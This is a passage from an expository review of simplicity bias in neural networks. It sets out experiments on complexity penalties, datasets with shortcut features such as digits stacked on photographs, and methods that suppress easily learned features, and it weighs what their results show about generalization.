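### Lowering complexity on purpose

Controlling the complexity measure is a better test than any correlation. The formula for effective degree is differentiable, so the researchers add it to the training loss, where gradient descent can reduce it. A constant multiplier sets the strength of this penalty. If raising complexity hurts generalization because simplicity helps, then lowering complexity should improve generalization, at least on targets that are simple enough.

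Accuracy generally rose:

| Network and task | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| The same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, average of five shifted versions of ImageNet | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| BERT (a language model), judging whether one sentence implies another | 70.3% | 71.1% |

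The penalty also helped game-playing agents on levels they hadn't seen. The gains on text are weak evidence, since the one in the table is smaller than the typical difference between two runs. The gains on ImageNet and CLIP are small but well outside the variation between runs.

Almost all of this concerns improving a network that already generalizes, so a three-point gain over 87.8% can't show that simplicity produced the original 87.8%.

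The penalty also does more than lower complexity. Computing it requires running the network on blends of real images, which ordinary training doesn't use. In the version with the best CIFAR-10 result, the penalty adds about 13 blended images for every real one. A version that adds only one blend per real image still reached 90.2% accuracy, so the amount of extra computation isn't the main reason for the gain. Mixup, which also trains on blended images, reached only 88.8%. The main version of the penalty uses the true labels at both ends of each path, but accuracy was still 90.0% without them.

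The penalty uses an unnormalized complexity measure, which depends on the size of a function's outputs as well as its shape. When the researchers trained networks to compute known polynomials, the scores rose with degree, from 0.72 for degree 1 to 1.17 for degree 2 and 2.92 for degree 5. But doubling the outputs of the degree-1 polynomial raised its score to 1.34, above the degree-2 score. The researchers limit this problem in classifiers by applying the measure to probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Even so, the penalty may partly work by discouraging abrupt, overconfident changes between classes.

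The most informative control replaces the real images at the ends of each path with random pixels. Effective degree measured on this noise still correlated with the generalization gap of the ResNet-18 networks, only slightly less than with real images. But penalizing the noise-based measure in the small vision transformer gave 87.3% accuracy, no better than ordinary training. The two results come from different architectures, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a measure that predicted generalization well did not improve it when penalized. The large observational studies couldn't separate correlation from cause in this way.

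The same control supports the mechanism claim by showing that adding just any penalty of this form isn't enough, but it also narrows the claim. Simple behaviour between real examples helps, while simplicity elsewhere seems to matter little.

Other ways of making the function smoother or the solution flatter did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, even after the researchers tuned the strength of each. Jacobian regularization, which penalizes how fast the outputs change as the input changes, reached 87.8%, and two methods that reduce sharpness reached 87.9%. The intervention on effective degree did improve accuracy, so whether simplicity appears to help this network depends on which complexity measure is tested.

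So the gains from lowering complexity also support the causal claim, but only for one measure and mostly by a few points. The penalty did not reduce reliance on a simple shortcut in a test that joins digits to photographs. The researchers also tracked effective degree, without penalizing it, while training a network on division with remainders. It rose while the network memorized, peaked around the time that the validation loss fell, and then declined. This suggests that the solution that generalized was simpler than the memorized one, although the decline began too late to be a clear cause of the improvement. Adding the penalty on remainder problems would be a sharper test, because networks with a weaker simplicity bias did better on some of them. If the mechanism claim is right, a strong enough penalty should make generalization worse on those problems.

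## Datasets in which the simple feature is the wrong one

The effective-degree penalty and large initial weights both change how a network trains. Researchers can also keep the network and its training the same and use data that changes how much simplicity helps. They build a dataset in which a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label, train an ordinary network on it, and scramble one of the features at test time. If accuracy falls to chance, the network was relying on that feature, and if accuracy stays the same, the network was ignoring it.

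These datasets avoid several of the confounds that affect complexity-raising interventions, because the network itself is standard. It is also easy to control for training difficulty by removing the simple feature and training the same network on the complex one. If the network learns the complex feature, neither trainability nor capacity explains why it didn't use that feature when both were present.

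### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this design in 2020. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset is a handwritten digit placed above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck.

They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images and measured how well each network's outputs separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the photographs left every score at 1.00, while scrambling the digits lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.53. The networks had ignored the photographs almost completely, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

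Digits are simpler than photographs, but their bright strokes on a black background may also be a stronger signal. Shah and colleagues therefore also built synthetic data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers. One number is a linear feature, positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The rest are slab features, in which the two classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line, so separating them takes four or six thresholds. All the features cover the same range and leave the same gap between the classes. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input.

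Networks trained on these data used only the linear feature, even when 249 slab features were also available. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the slab features, with the same number of training examples.

Making the initial weights ten times larger or smaller had no effect, which fits the earlier finding that weight scale barely changes the prior of ReLU networks. Starting from a network that already relied on slabs did help. After further training, that network also used the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs.

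### How the simple feature gets ahead

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) analyse where this preference comes from in networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. At first the network's outputs are close to zero, so its units barely affect each other's training. Each unit grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how well its response matches the labels.

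In a simplified case, the linear feature is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The slab feature is 0 in the negative class and either +1 or −1, equally often, in the positive class. A ReLU unit aligned with the linear feature responds to every positive example, while one aligned with the slab responds to only half of them. By Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula, the first unit grows twice as fast, so when it has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown about 32-fold.

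They prove that the fastest-growing units soon dominate the network, and that these units point in a few directions that depend on the data, not on the number of units. This early growth favours features that a single unit can learn easily. Such features are usually simple, but the theory doesn't involve the complexity of the final function.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the stacked images, in which each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its final features to recognize the photographs in images where the digits were random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. Since chance is 10%, the features still contained some information about the photographs.

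When the classifier had a small penalty on large weights, longer training reduced that accuracy by about eight points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs seems to have weakened but not disappeared.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

On the stacked images, the digit predicts the label perfectly as long as new images come from the same source. Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less predictive than the complex ones. They moved 10% of the examples into the gap around zero on the linear feature, at positions unrelated to their labels. A rule based on this feature can guess half of those labels correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%. A rule based on any one of the 49 seven-band slab features could still reach 100%.

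Networks trained on 40,000 of these examples reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%, and scrambling showed that they relied only on the linear feature. Without that feature, the same networks reached about 100% using the slabs. For each network, Shah and colleagues report the best of 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, with up to 10 million training steps, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. The test examples came from the same distribution as the training data, so a preference for simple features can hurt in-distribution generalization too.

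The networks reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%. The linear rule gets about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples wrong, so the networks must have memorized most of these exceptions. One threshold with that many exceptions is almost certainly a more complex function than six thresholds that fit every example. If simplicity bias meant finding the simplest function that fits the data, the networks should have used a slab.

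Gradient descent seems to have learned the simplest useful feature first and then corrected the errors that feature left. Once a network has learned the linear feature, about 90% of the examples produce very little error signal. The network can then learn the slabs only from the roughly 4,000 examples in the gap, which may be too few. If so, the harm comes from a bias toward simple features early in training, which can make the final function more complex.

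### The cost of describing a feature

Marty and colleagues give a more quantitative account of which feature a network will use. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. You could first describe a model that predicts the labels, then send whatever extra information they need to recover the exact labels. This is a two-part code. For N examples, its average length in bits is

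L + N × h,

where L is the cost of describing the model and h is the average cost per label given the model. A label costs −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so a label the model was certain of costs nothing, and one it considered a coin flip costs 1 bit.

An ideal compressor chooses the model with the lowest total. With few examples it prefers a cheap model that predicts poorly, because L makes up most of the total. It switches to a more expensive model that predicts better when N exceeds

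(L_strong − L_weak) / (h_weak − h_strong).

For example, suppose colour predicts the label 75% of the time and shape predicts it perfectly. Encoding each label then takes 0.81 bits using colour and 0 bits using shape. If the colour model takes 20 bits to describe and the shape model takes 2,000, the compressor switches from colour to shape at 1,980/0.81, or about 2,440 examples. The colour model and its labels take 831 bits in total for 1,000 examples and about 8,130 for 10,000, while the total for shape is 2,000 bits in both cases. If colour were right 90% of the time, it would need 0.47 bits per label, and the compressor would switch at about 4,220 examples.

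The formula also suggests why the networks of Shah and colleagues never switched. On the stacked images, the digit predicts the label at least as accurately as the photograph, so extra data never justifies the photograph's longer description. In the task with the imperfect linear feature, that feature leaves 1 bit to encode for each of the 10% of labels it can't predict and none for the rest. That averages 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If describing a slab took 10,000 bits more than describing the linear feature, an ideal compressor would keep the linear feature until it had 100,000 examples. Training the same networks on far more data would test this explanation.

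Nobody can calculate L, the length of the shortest possible description of a trained network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns. They make one feature informative, scramble the others, and train new networks on larger and larger sets. Their estimate of L is the total extra loss on upcoming examples before the network has learned the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network can learn from few examples.

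Marty and colleagues' measure of simplicity comes close to the circular definition of simplicity as whatever networks learn first. They avoid complete circularity by measuring each feature separately and then predicting which one a network will use when several are present. But their successful predictions don't show that the preferred features are simple in any sense independent of the network.

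#### When more data helps or hurts

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and some images had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge. The images came from two environments. Red meant a high digit in one environment and a low digit in the other, so colour was useful by itself only if one environment was more common. Each environment had its own list of random watermark patterns. A network that memorized the lists could tell which environment a watermarked image came from and interpret its colour correctly.

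In one scenario, 75% of the images came from the same environment, there were no informative watermarks, and the digit's shape always gave the right label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more. More data made them more robust because it made colour too inaccurate a shortcut to keep.

In the other scenario, the environments were equally common, each had 50 watermarks, and 15% of the labels did not match the digit's shape. A rule based on shape could therefore reach only 85% accuracy. Colour still matched the wrong labels, so a rule that combined colour and watermark could reach 100%. Networks relied on shape when trained on intermediate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks as the training set grew. More data made them less robust, because the watermark rule would fail in a new environment. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal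 this, because the watermark rule is more accurate on data from the same source.

In this second scenario, the simple feature is the right one, and the network's preference for it protects against learning the complex shortcut until the training set gets too large. If a task has both a simple shortcut and a complex one, the network may be robust only when the training set is of intermediate size.

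Marty and colleagues also varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across these versions, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The main difference was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, while real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switch point. The researchers tested only small fully connected networks on 32 × 32 images, because estimating L requires training a new network for every dataset size. They acknowledge that real features are rarely so easy to separate.

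### A simplicity penalty on the stacked images

A penalty on complexity is unlikely to help a network that already relies on a feature that is too simple. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* tests this by training a small vision transformer on the stacked digits and photographs, with and without the effective-degree penalty.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
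|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| Photographs scrambled | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| Digits scrambled | 48.05% | 47.95% |

The penalty made no real difference. However, this test can't show whether the penalty increases reliance on the shortcut, because the ordinary network already relied on the digits entirely. If the digit predicted the label only 90% of the time, reliance could rise or fall.

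By contrast, the penalty improved CLIP's accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. The gains were largest on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, where the larger CLIP model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 39.8%. Greater simplicity can therefore help with some changes in the data between training and use. The stacked images are an extreme case in which the one feature that changes is also the simplest.

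### Groups with harder examples

A preference for what is easy might also do harm when the data contain no shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, study datasets in which one group of examples is harder than another, although both have the same size and mix of labels. They train a separate network on each group and measure the gap in test accuracy between the groups, then train one network on both groups and measure the gap again. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first.

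One of their tasks, built from CIFAR-100, combines an easy distinction between flowers and aquatic mammals with a hard one between medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network has to give flowers and medium-sized mammals one label, and aquatic mammals and carnivores the other. Across 30 tasks of this kind, ResNet-18 had an amplification factor of 1.19. If training on each group separately gave accuracies of 95% and 75%, for instance, training on both together would widen the gap from 20 percentage points to about 24. LeNet, a much smaller network, had a factor of 0.84, possibly because it did badly on both groups.

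Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern in photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from FairFace, a collection of faces, after giving each racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. The network's accuracy on faces that annotators had labelled as Black trailed its accuracy on most other groups by more than training a separate network on each group would suggest. The gaps for faces labelled as white were smaller than expected. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, accuracy was lower than expected for images from the poorest quarter of homes, although the income groups didn't have the same mix of objects.

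These results are good evidence that balancing a dataset doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups, but weaker evidence that simplicity bias causes the remaining differences. The factor of 1.19 has an uncertainty of 0.12, so the average effect is not very firmly established. In addition, Bell and Sagun measure difficulty by test accuracy, which could be low for a group because its images are blurry or its labels unreliable, even if the underlying rule is simple.

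Two of Bell and Sagun's experiments also fit poorly with the idea that a preference for simple functions causes the amplification. Widening ResNet-18 reduced the amplification factor almost to 1. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of the functions random networks compute, so competition for limited capacity may explain the amplification better. Bell and Sagun also added a penalty that pushes the size of the network's gradients toward a chosen value. They describe low values as favouring simpler functions and high values as favouring more complex ones. If a preference for simple functions caused the amplification, low values should have increased the factor, but every value they tried brought it below 1.

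### Consequences for the universality and mechanism claims

The stacked images are weaker evidence against the universality claim than they seem, because nothing in the training data indicates that the digits will stop being reliable. If the photographs became unreliable instead, a network that used only the digits would be robust. The experiment refutes the idea that simple features are always safer out-of-distribution, but it can't show that relying on the digits was a bad choice given the training data.

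The task with an imperfect linear feature is a better counterexample. Its complex features are perfectly accurate, the network can learn them from the same number of examples, and the test data come from the same source as the training data. The network loses only about five percentage points of accuracy, on artificial data, but even a small exception of this kind refutes a universal claim.

These datasets don't refute the mechanism claim, because a preference for simple functions should hurt when the simple rule is wrong. But they provide little evidence for it either. Most of the experiments never change the strength of the network's bias, so they can't show how much that bias helps networks generalize on ordinary data. The memorized exceptions also suggest that defenders of the claim need to specify whether they mean a bias toward simple features during training or toward simple functions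 at the end.

It would be more informative to combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could train networks with weaker simplicity biases, such as those with learned activation functions, on the data with the imperfect linear feature. Suppose these networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, but did worse than ordinary networks when the linear feature was perfect and training examples were scarce. That would be a crossover on targets whose complexity the experimenters had set.

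## What follows for suppressing easily learned features

When researchers push a network toward complex functions, test accuracy often falls. Suppressing easily learned features doesn't necessarily have the same effect, even though these features are usually simple and a network that can't use them has to fit the data in a more complicated way.

This doesn't follow, because a network can learn a more complex function for two reasons. Its bias toward simple functions may be weaker, as when a tanh network starts from large weights. Or the bias may be just as strong, but the simplest function that fits the data is no longer available.

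### A classifier that loses its colour cue

Suppose the task is to tell apples from bananas, and the training set contains 100 of the 200 possible pictures. Every apple in the training set is red and every banana is yellow. A rule based on colour takes 20 bits to describe, and a rule based on shape takes 60. Both fit the training set, but only the shape rule classifies a yellow apple correctly.

Many other functions fit the training set by chance and are right on about half of the remaining pictures. Each of the roughly 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits has a probability of 2^(−100) of fitting 100 labels by chance, so about 2^(K−100) of them do. As before, we give each function a weight of 2^(−aK), where a larger value of a means a stronger preference for simplicity.

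| Situation | Colour rule | Shape rule | All lucky functions of 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference (a = 1) | 2^(−20) | 2^(−60) | 2^(−100) |
| Same preference, greyscale pictures | unavailable | 2^(−60) | 2^(−100) |
| Weaker preference (a = 0.5) | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) | 1 |

With the ordinary preference for simplicity, the colour rule gets by far the most weight. Converting the pictures to greyscale gives the shape rule the most weight, about a trillion times that of all the 200-bit lucky functions together. Halving a instead gives those lucky functions together about 1,000 times the weight of the colour rule and a billion times that of the shape rule. The learner therefore still generalizes after losing colour, but not after losing much of its preference for simplicity. The learned function becomes more complex in both cases, so measuring complexity alone isn't enough to distinguish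 the two interventions.

Removing colour still means the learner needs more training examples for the same guarantee. By the finite-class bound, a 60-bit rule needs about three times as many as a 20-bit one. If all future apples are red and all future bananas yellow, removing colour brings no benefit. And if no fairly simple rule had been left once colour was gone, the learner would have needed luck to pick a function that generalizes.

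### Models that have to use different features

Real suppression methods are rarely as clean as converting pictures to greyscale, because the feature to remove isn't specified in advance. One approach, from Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, is to train many classifiers together and penalize each pair for relying on the same features. They detect shared features using each classifier's input gradient, which lists how much its top score would change if each input changed slightly. The penalty is the dot product of two classifiers' gradients, summed over all pairs and training examples.

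For example, suppose the inputs are one number for colour and one for shape. Two classifiers that use only colour might both have the gradient (2, 0), for a penalty of 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. If one switches to shape, its gradient becomes (0, 2) and the penalty falls to 0. Each classifier also has to fit the training labels, which prevents it from avoiding the penalty by ignoring both inputs.

The researchers tested this on an extended version of the stacked digits and photographs. Each image was a collage of four blocks, showing a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, any one block was enough to predict the label. At test time, only one block still predicted it. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each block, with chance at 50%.

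| Informative block | 32 ordinary classifiers | 96 penalized classifiers | Trained with only this block informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

The ordinary classifiers all used only the digit, even though they started from different random weights. The penalized classifiers, as a group, used all four blocks, but even the one that was best at recognizing the digit was about four points worse than an ordinary classifier. More of them relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two blocks, so the preference for some features over others seems to have persisted despite the penalty.

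Teney and colleagues also used the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR), a set of photographs of six activities. In training, each activity has a typical background, such as rock for climbing, and in testing it has a different one, such as ice. The penalty raised the average accuracy of 64 classifiers from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the best classifier's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The researchers attribute this to the penalized classifiers being more complex. But Jacobian regularization, which favours smoother functions, did nearly as well (63.7% on average and 67.0% at best), which makes it doubtful that greater complexity produced the gain.

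They infer that the classifiers became more complex from the assumption that ordinary training finds the simplest function, so any different function must be more complex. That assumption is a reasonable guess for the collages, but the memorized exceptions in Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary networks don't always end with the simplest function.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, come closer to the greyscale example. They used a frozen ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a small network to classify pictures from those numbers and looked for the directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that it relied on. For binary Imagenette, a two-class set of photographs, one direction was almost enough to determine the network's answer. When they combined one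 picture's component along that direction with the remaining components of another picture, the answer matched the first picture's label 89.9% of the time and the second's 49.5% of the time.

They then deleted the direction from all the data and trained a new network on what was left. They kept the architecture and training procedure the same, so nothing obvious would have weakened the preference for simple functions. The new network still classified the pictures with high accuracy, but its boundary between the classes was visibly more curved, as we would expect if training finds the simplest rule still available.

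The two networks also made somewhat different mistakes. With ordinary training from new random weights, a second network avoided only 3.9% of the mistakes made by the more accurate of the two. With the direction deleted, it avoided 21.2%. Averaging the outputs of the original and new networks gave better accuracy under random noise than averaging the outputs of two ordinary networks, but a network can resist noise while still relying on a shortcut.

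### Erasing features inside the network

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, suppress features while a single network is training. Their method relies on the observation that simple features tend to be available in a network's early layers. It alternates between two steps:

1. The main network trains as usual. Meanwhile, a small auxiliary network attached to one of its middle layers learns to predict the label from whatever that layer already contains. The auxiliary network's error signal doesn't reach the main network, so it finds existing features without strengthening them.
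2. At regular intervals, training freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the main network's layers below it until the auxiliary network can only guess.

The loss in the second step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary network's output and an equal probability for every class. With two classes, the loss is 2.31 when the auxiliary network gives one class a probability of 99%, and its minimum is 0.69, when both classes get 50%. Attaching the auxiliary network to a later layer, or making it larger, lets the sieve find and erase more complex features.

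Tiwari and Shenoy first tried this on handwritten 0s and 1s whose colour also revealed the label. They chose the method's settings using validation images with random colours. On test images where colour was uninformative, accuracy was 57.0% with ordinary training and 99.5% with the sieve.

The method did much worse on the stacked digits and photographs. With the digits scrambled, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%. With the photographs scrambled, accuracy fell from 100% to 48.9%, so the network had stopped using the digit without learning much from the photograph.

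Erasing a feature inside the network is evidently not the same as removing it from the data. The layers the sieve alters must also represent the photograph's features, and Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the two steps can interfere. This failure plausibly occurred because training became harder, since standard networks can learn from the photographs alone and the sieve does not obviously weaken the general preference for simple functions.

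Another danger is that later learning may depend on the suppressed feature. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Partway through training, the models' attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, suddenly begins to follow the grammatical links in a sentence. This structure then stops improving while the loss keeps falling steeply, and grammatical abilities appear in a separate stage. The paper treats the attention structure as one of the simpler functions that models tend to learn early in training.

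A structure of this kind could be competing with better ways to predict words, in which case suppressing it for a while might help. Or grammatical abilities could build on it, in which case suppressing it throughout training would do harm. Either explanation fits the order in which the structure and the abilities appear. A method that erases whatever is available early, at regular intervals until training ends, treats both cases the same way. When to stop suppressing a feature could matter as much as which feature to suppress.

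### Keeping one feature from starving the rest

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, suggest changing the loss instead. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the error signal from a training example is

1/(1 + e^z),

where z is the network's output in the direction of the correct label. The signal is 0.5 when the network is undecided (z = 0) and about 0.007 when z = 5. If colour alone is enough to bring every example to z = 5, the signal for learning shape is about 75 times weaker than it was at the start. The researchers call this gradient starvation, and prove that it occurs in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength overlap.

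The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of (λ/2)z² for each example, where z is the network's output. The total loss is then lowest at a moderate output, such as z ≈ 1.6 (84% confidence) when λ = 0.1. One feature usually can't bring all the examples to the same output, so other features remain useful after the network has learned the easy one. In the theory of very wide networks, the penalty removes the coupling through which strong features hold back weak ones.

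Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits from two training environments. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, but only 10% in testing. The labels were noisy, so even a perfect rule based on shape could reach only 75% accuracy.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
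| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty nearly tripled test accuracy, but it didn't stop the network from learning colour. When the images contained only colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both had 9.4% accuracy. The ordinary network was completely confident in its wrong answers, but the penalised network was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test environment, and they warn that such data may not always be available.

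The penalty also seems to need some training examples in which the easy feature doesn't predict the label. When Teney and colleagues tried it on their collages, in which the digit always predicted the label, accuracy on the other three blocks stayed at chance.

### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods assume that the easy feature keeps the network from learning better ones. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show that the network often learns the better features anyway. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

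The network did badly on these unusual combinations. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it made the most errors, was 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any unusual combinations reached 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones.

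It is easy to see how a network can know about birds and still get them wrong. Suppose its last layer computes

3 × background + 1 × bird,

where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. It doesn't need a better bird detector, only a smaller weight on the background.

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues propose, therefore replaces only the last layer of the network, training a new one on a small set of images in which all the combinations are equally common. A penalty drives many of the new weights to zero, so the method removes the shortcut but still favours a simple rule based on the remaining features. This closely resembles the greyscale example. Training is also easier, since fitting one layer to fixed features is logistic regression.

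The method can fail when the shortcut is always right. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that stacked a digit, which served as the shortcut, with a second picture. When the digit was right 99% or 95% of the time, a network given a new last layer could classify the second picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit was always right, this still worked if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph.

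Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, used four classes to measure what the network is missing. One digit always appeared with a photograph of a car or a cat, and the other with a photograph of a truck or a dog. The digit separated cats from dogs, but the network needed the photograph to separate cats from cars. When digits and photographs were paired at random at test time, the network was right 49.2% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 68.1%, about halfway to the 87.8% reached by a network trained on photographs alone.

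Before retraining, the network told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, but it labeled 99% of dogs as cats when they appeared with the digit used for cats. It had evidently learned from the photographs only the distinctions it couldn't make from the digit.

### What the methods cost on ordinary data

If suppression works by discarding a feature that predicts the label, accuracy on data from the original source should fall, and it usually does, by a few points. The table includes two more tasks with known shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a sign of contradiction.

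| Task and method | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, new last layer | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| CelebA, new last layer | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| CelebA, spectral decoupling | 94.6% → 91.6% | 40.4% → 83.2% |
| MultiNLI, new last layer | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |

The losses in average accuracy resemble those from complexity-raising interventions but probably have a different cause. A network that ignores the background loses useful information whenever backgrounds are as informative as they were in training. In the coloured digits, a rule based on colour alone would be right about 85% of the time on data from the training environments, while one based on shape can't exceed 75%. A network that uses shape instead of colour loses this advantage however simple its shape rule is. A fall in in-distribution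 accuracy after suppression therefore doesn't show that simplicity was helping, nor does a rise in out-of-distribution accuracy show that complexity was.

When a dataset has no obvious shortcut, suppressing easily learned features can leave ordinary accuracy intact. On CIFAR-10, spectral decoupling barely changed accuracy on ordinary images (92.8% to 92.9%) but raised accuracy on images altered by an adversarial attack from 30.1% to 67.7%.

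Tiwari and Shenoy report that the sieve raised in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, from 90.8% to 97.8%. However, they seem to have measured this accuracy on the same validation images they used to choose the settings. On ImageNet-A, whose images are separate, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%.

Comparisons between methods are shakier than comparisons within a study, because the ordinary networks differ so much. BAR illustrates this well:

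| Method on BAR | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Feature sieve, settings chosen on test-like images | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Feature sieve, settings chosen on training-like images | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| Diverse classifiers, average of 64 | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| Spectral decoupling, average of 64 | 62.0% | 64.3% |

The baselines span almost 27 points, which is more than most of the gains. The sieve's baseline of 51.9% appears to come from the study that introduced the dataset, since Teney and colleagues list the same figure with the same uncertainty. They got 62.0% by ordinary training of a small classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-50, a larger network than the sieve's ResNet-18. The sieve still had the highest accuracy, but it is unclear how much of its 20- or 30-point gain comes from erasing features.

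These studies also offer little direct evidence about how complex their networks' learned functions were, and measuring this afterwards could mislead. Chang and colleagues show that measures based on how much a network's output changes can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. Spectral decoupling shrinks the outputs, so it could make a function look simpler by such a measure even if it added several features.

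### Which easy feature is the shortcut?

The training data often can't show which feature a network should use. Teney and colleagues point out that someone could use the BAR photographs, with the same labels, to train a network to recognize places instead of activities. The background would then be the right feature and the person's activity the shortcut. No penalty computed from the photographs and labels alone can distinguish the two tasks.

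The information has to come from somewhere else, and every method here gets some of it from the examples used to choose a model or its settings. For last-layer retraining, somebody has to collect examples that break the shortcut and label them by group. Teney and colleagues choose a classifier after training and report the one with the best test accuracy, which is what a perfect selection method would achieve. The sieve has no built-in criterion for which features are bad, so Tiwari and Shenoy could make it preserve either colour or shape on the coloured digits just by changing the validation images.

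Other remedies depend on the same knowledge. Gong and Fu (2023), in *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias*, found that distorting the simple features or balancing the kinds of examples in the data reduced simplicity bias more effectively than adding training data. But someone has to identify the simple features before distorting them, and has to know which ones are harmful in order to distort only those.

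Even without this knowledge, there is a case for suppressing easy features. One reason is the too-good-to-be-true prior. The harder a task is, the more wrong rules there can be that are simpler than the right one. Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every example right but never learns chess. They argue that the problem is the network's failure to learn chess, not that it learns to follow the arrows.

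The sieve also did well on BAR when Tiwari and Shenoy chose its settings using only images with the usual backgrounds, although the weak baseline makes the size of the benefit uncertain. This result is probably the best evidence here that suppression can help without examples where the shortcut fails. It would be more convincing if the same settings also did not hurt performance on tasks where the easiest feature is the right one.

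Suppressing easily learned features in general could easily do harm on such tasks. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant features are reliable. Shortcuts can also be complex. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, the shortcut was a watermark more complex than the shape feature, so suppressing shape would have pushed networks toward the watermark. A simplicity bias can also help when conditions change, as Chang and colleagues found that a stronger one usually helped their ResNets on newly collected photographs.

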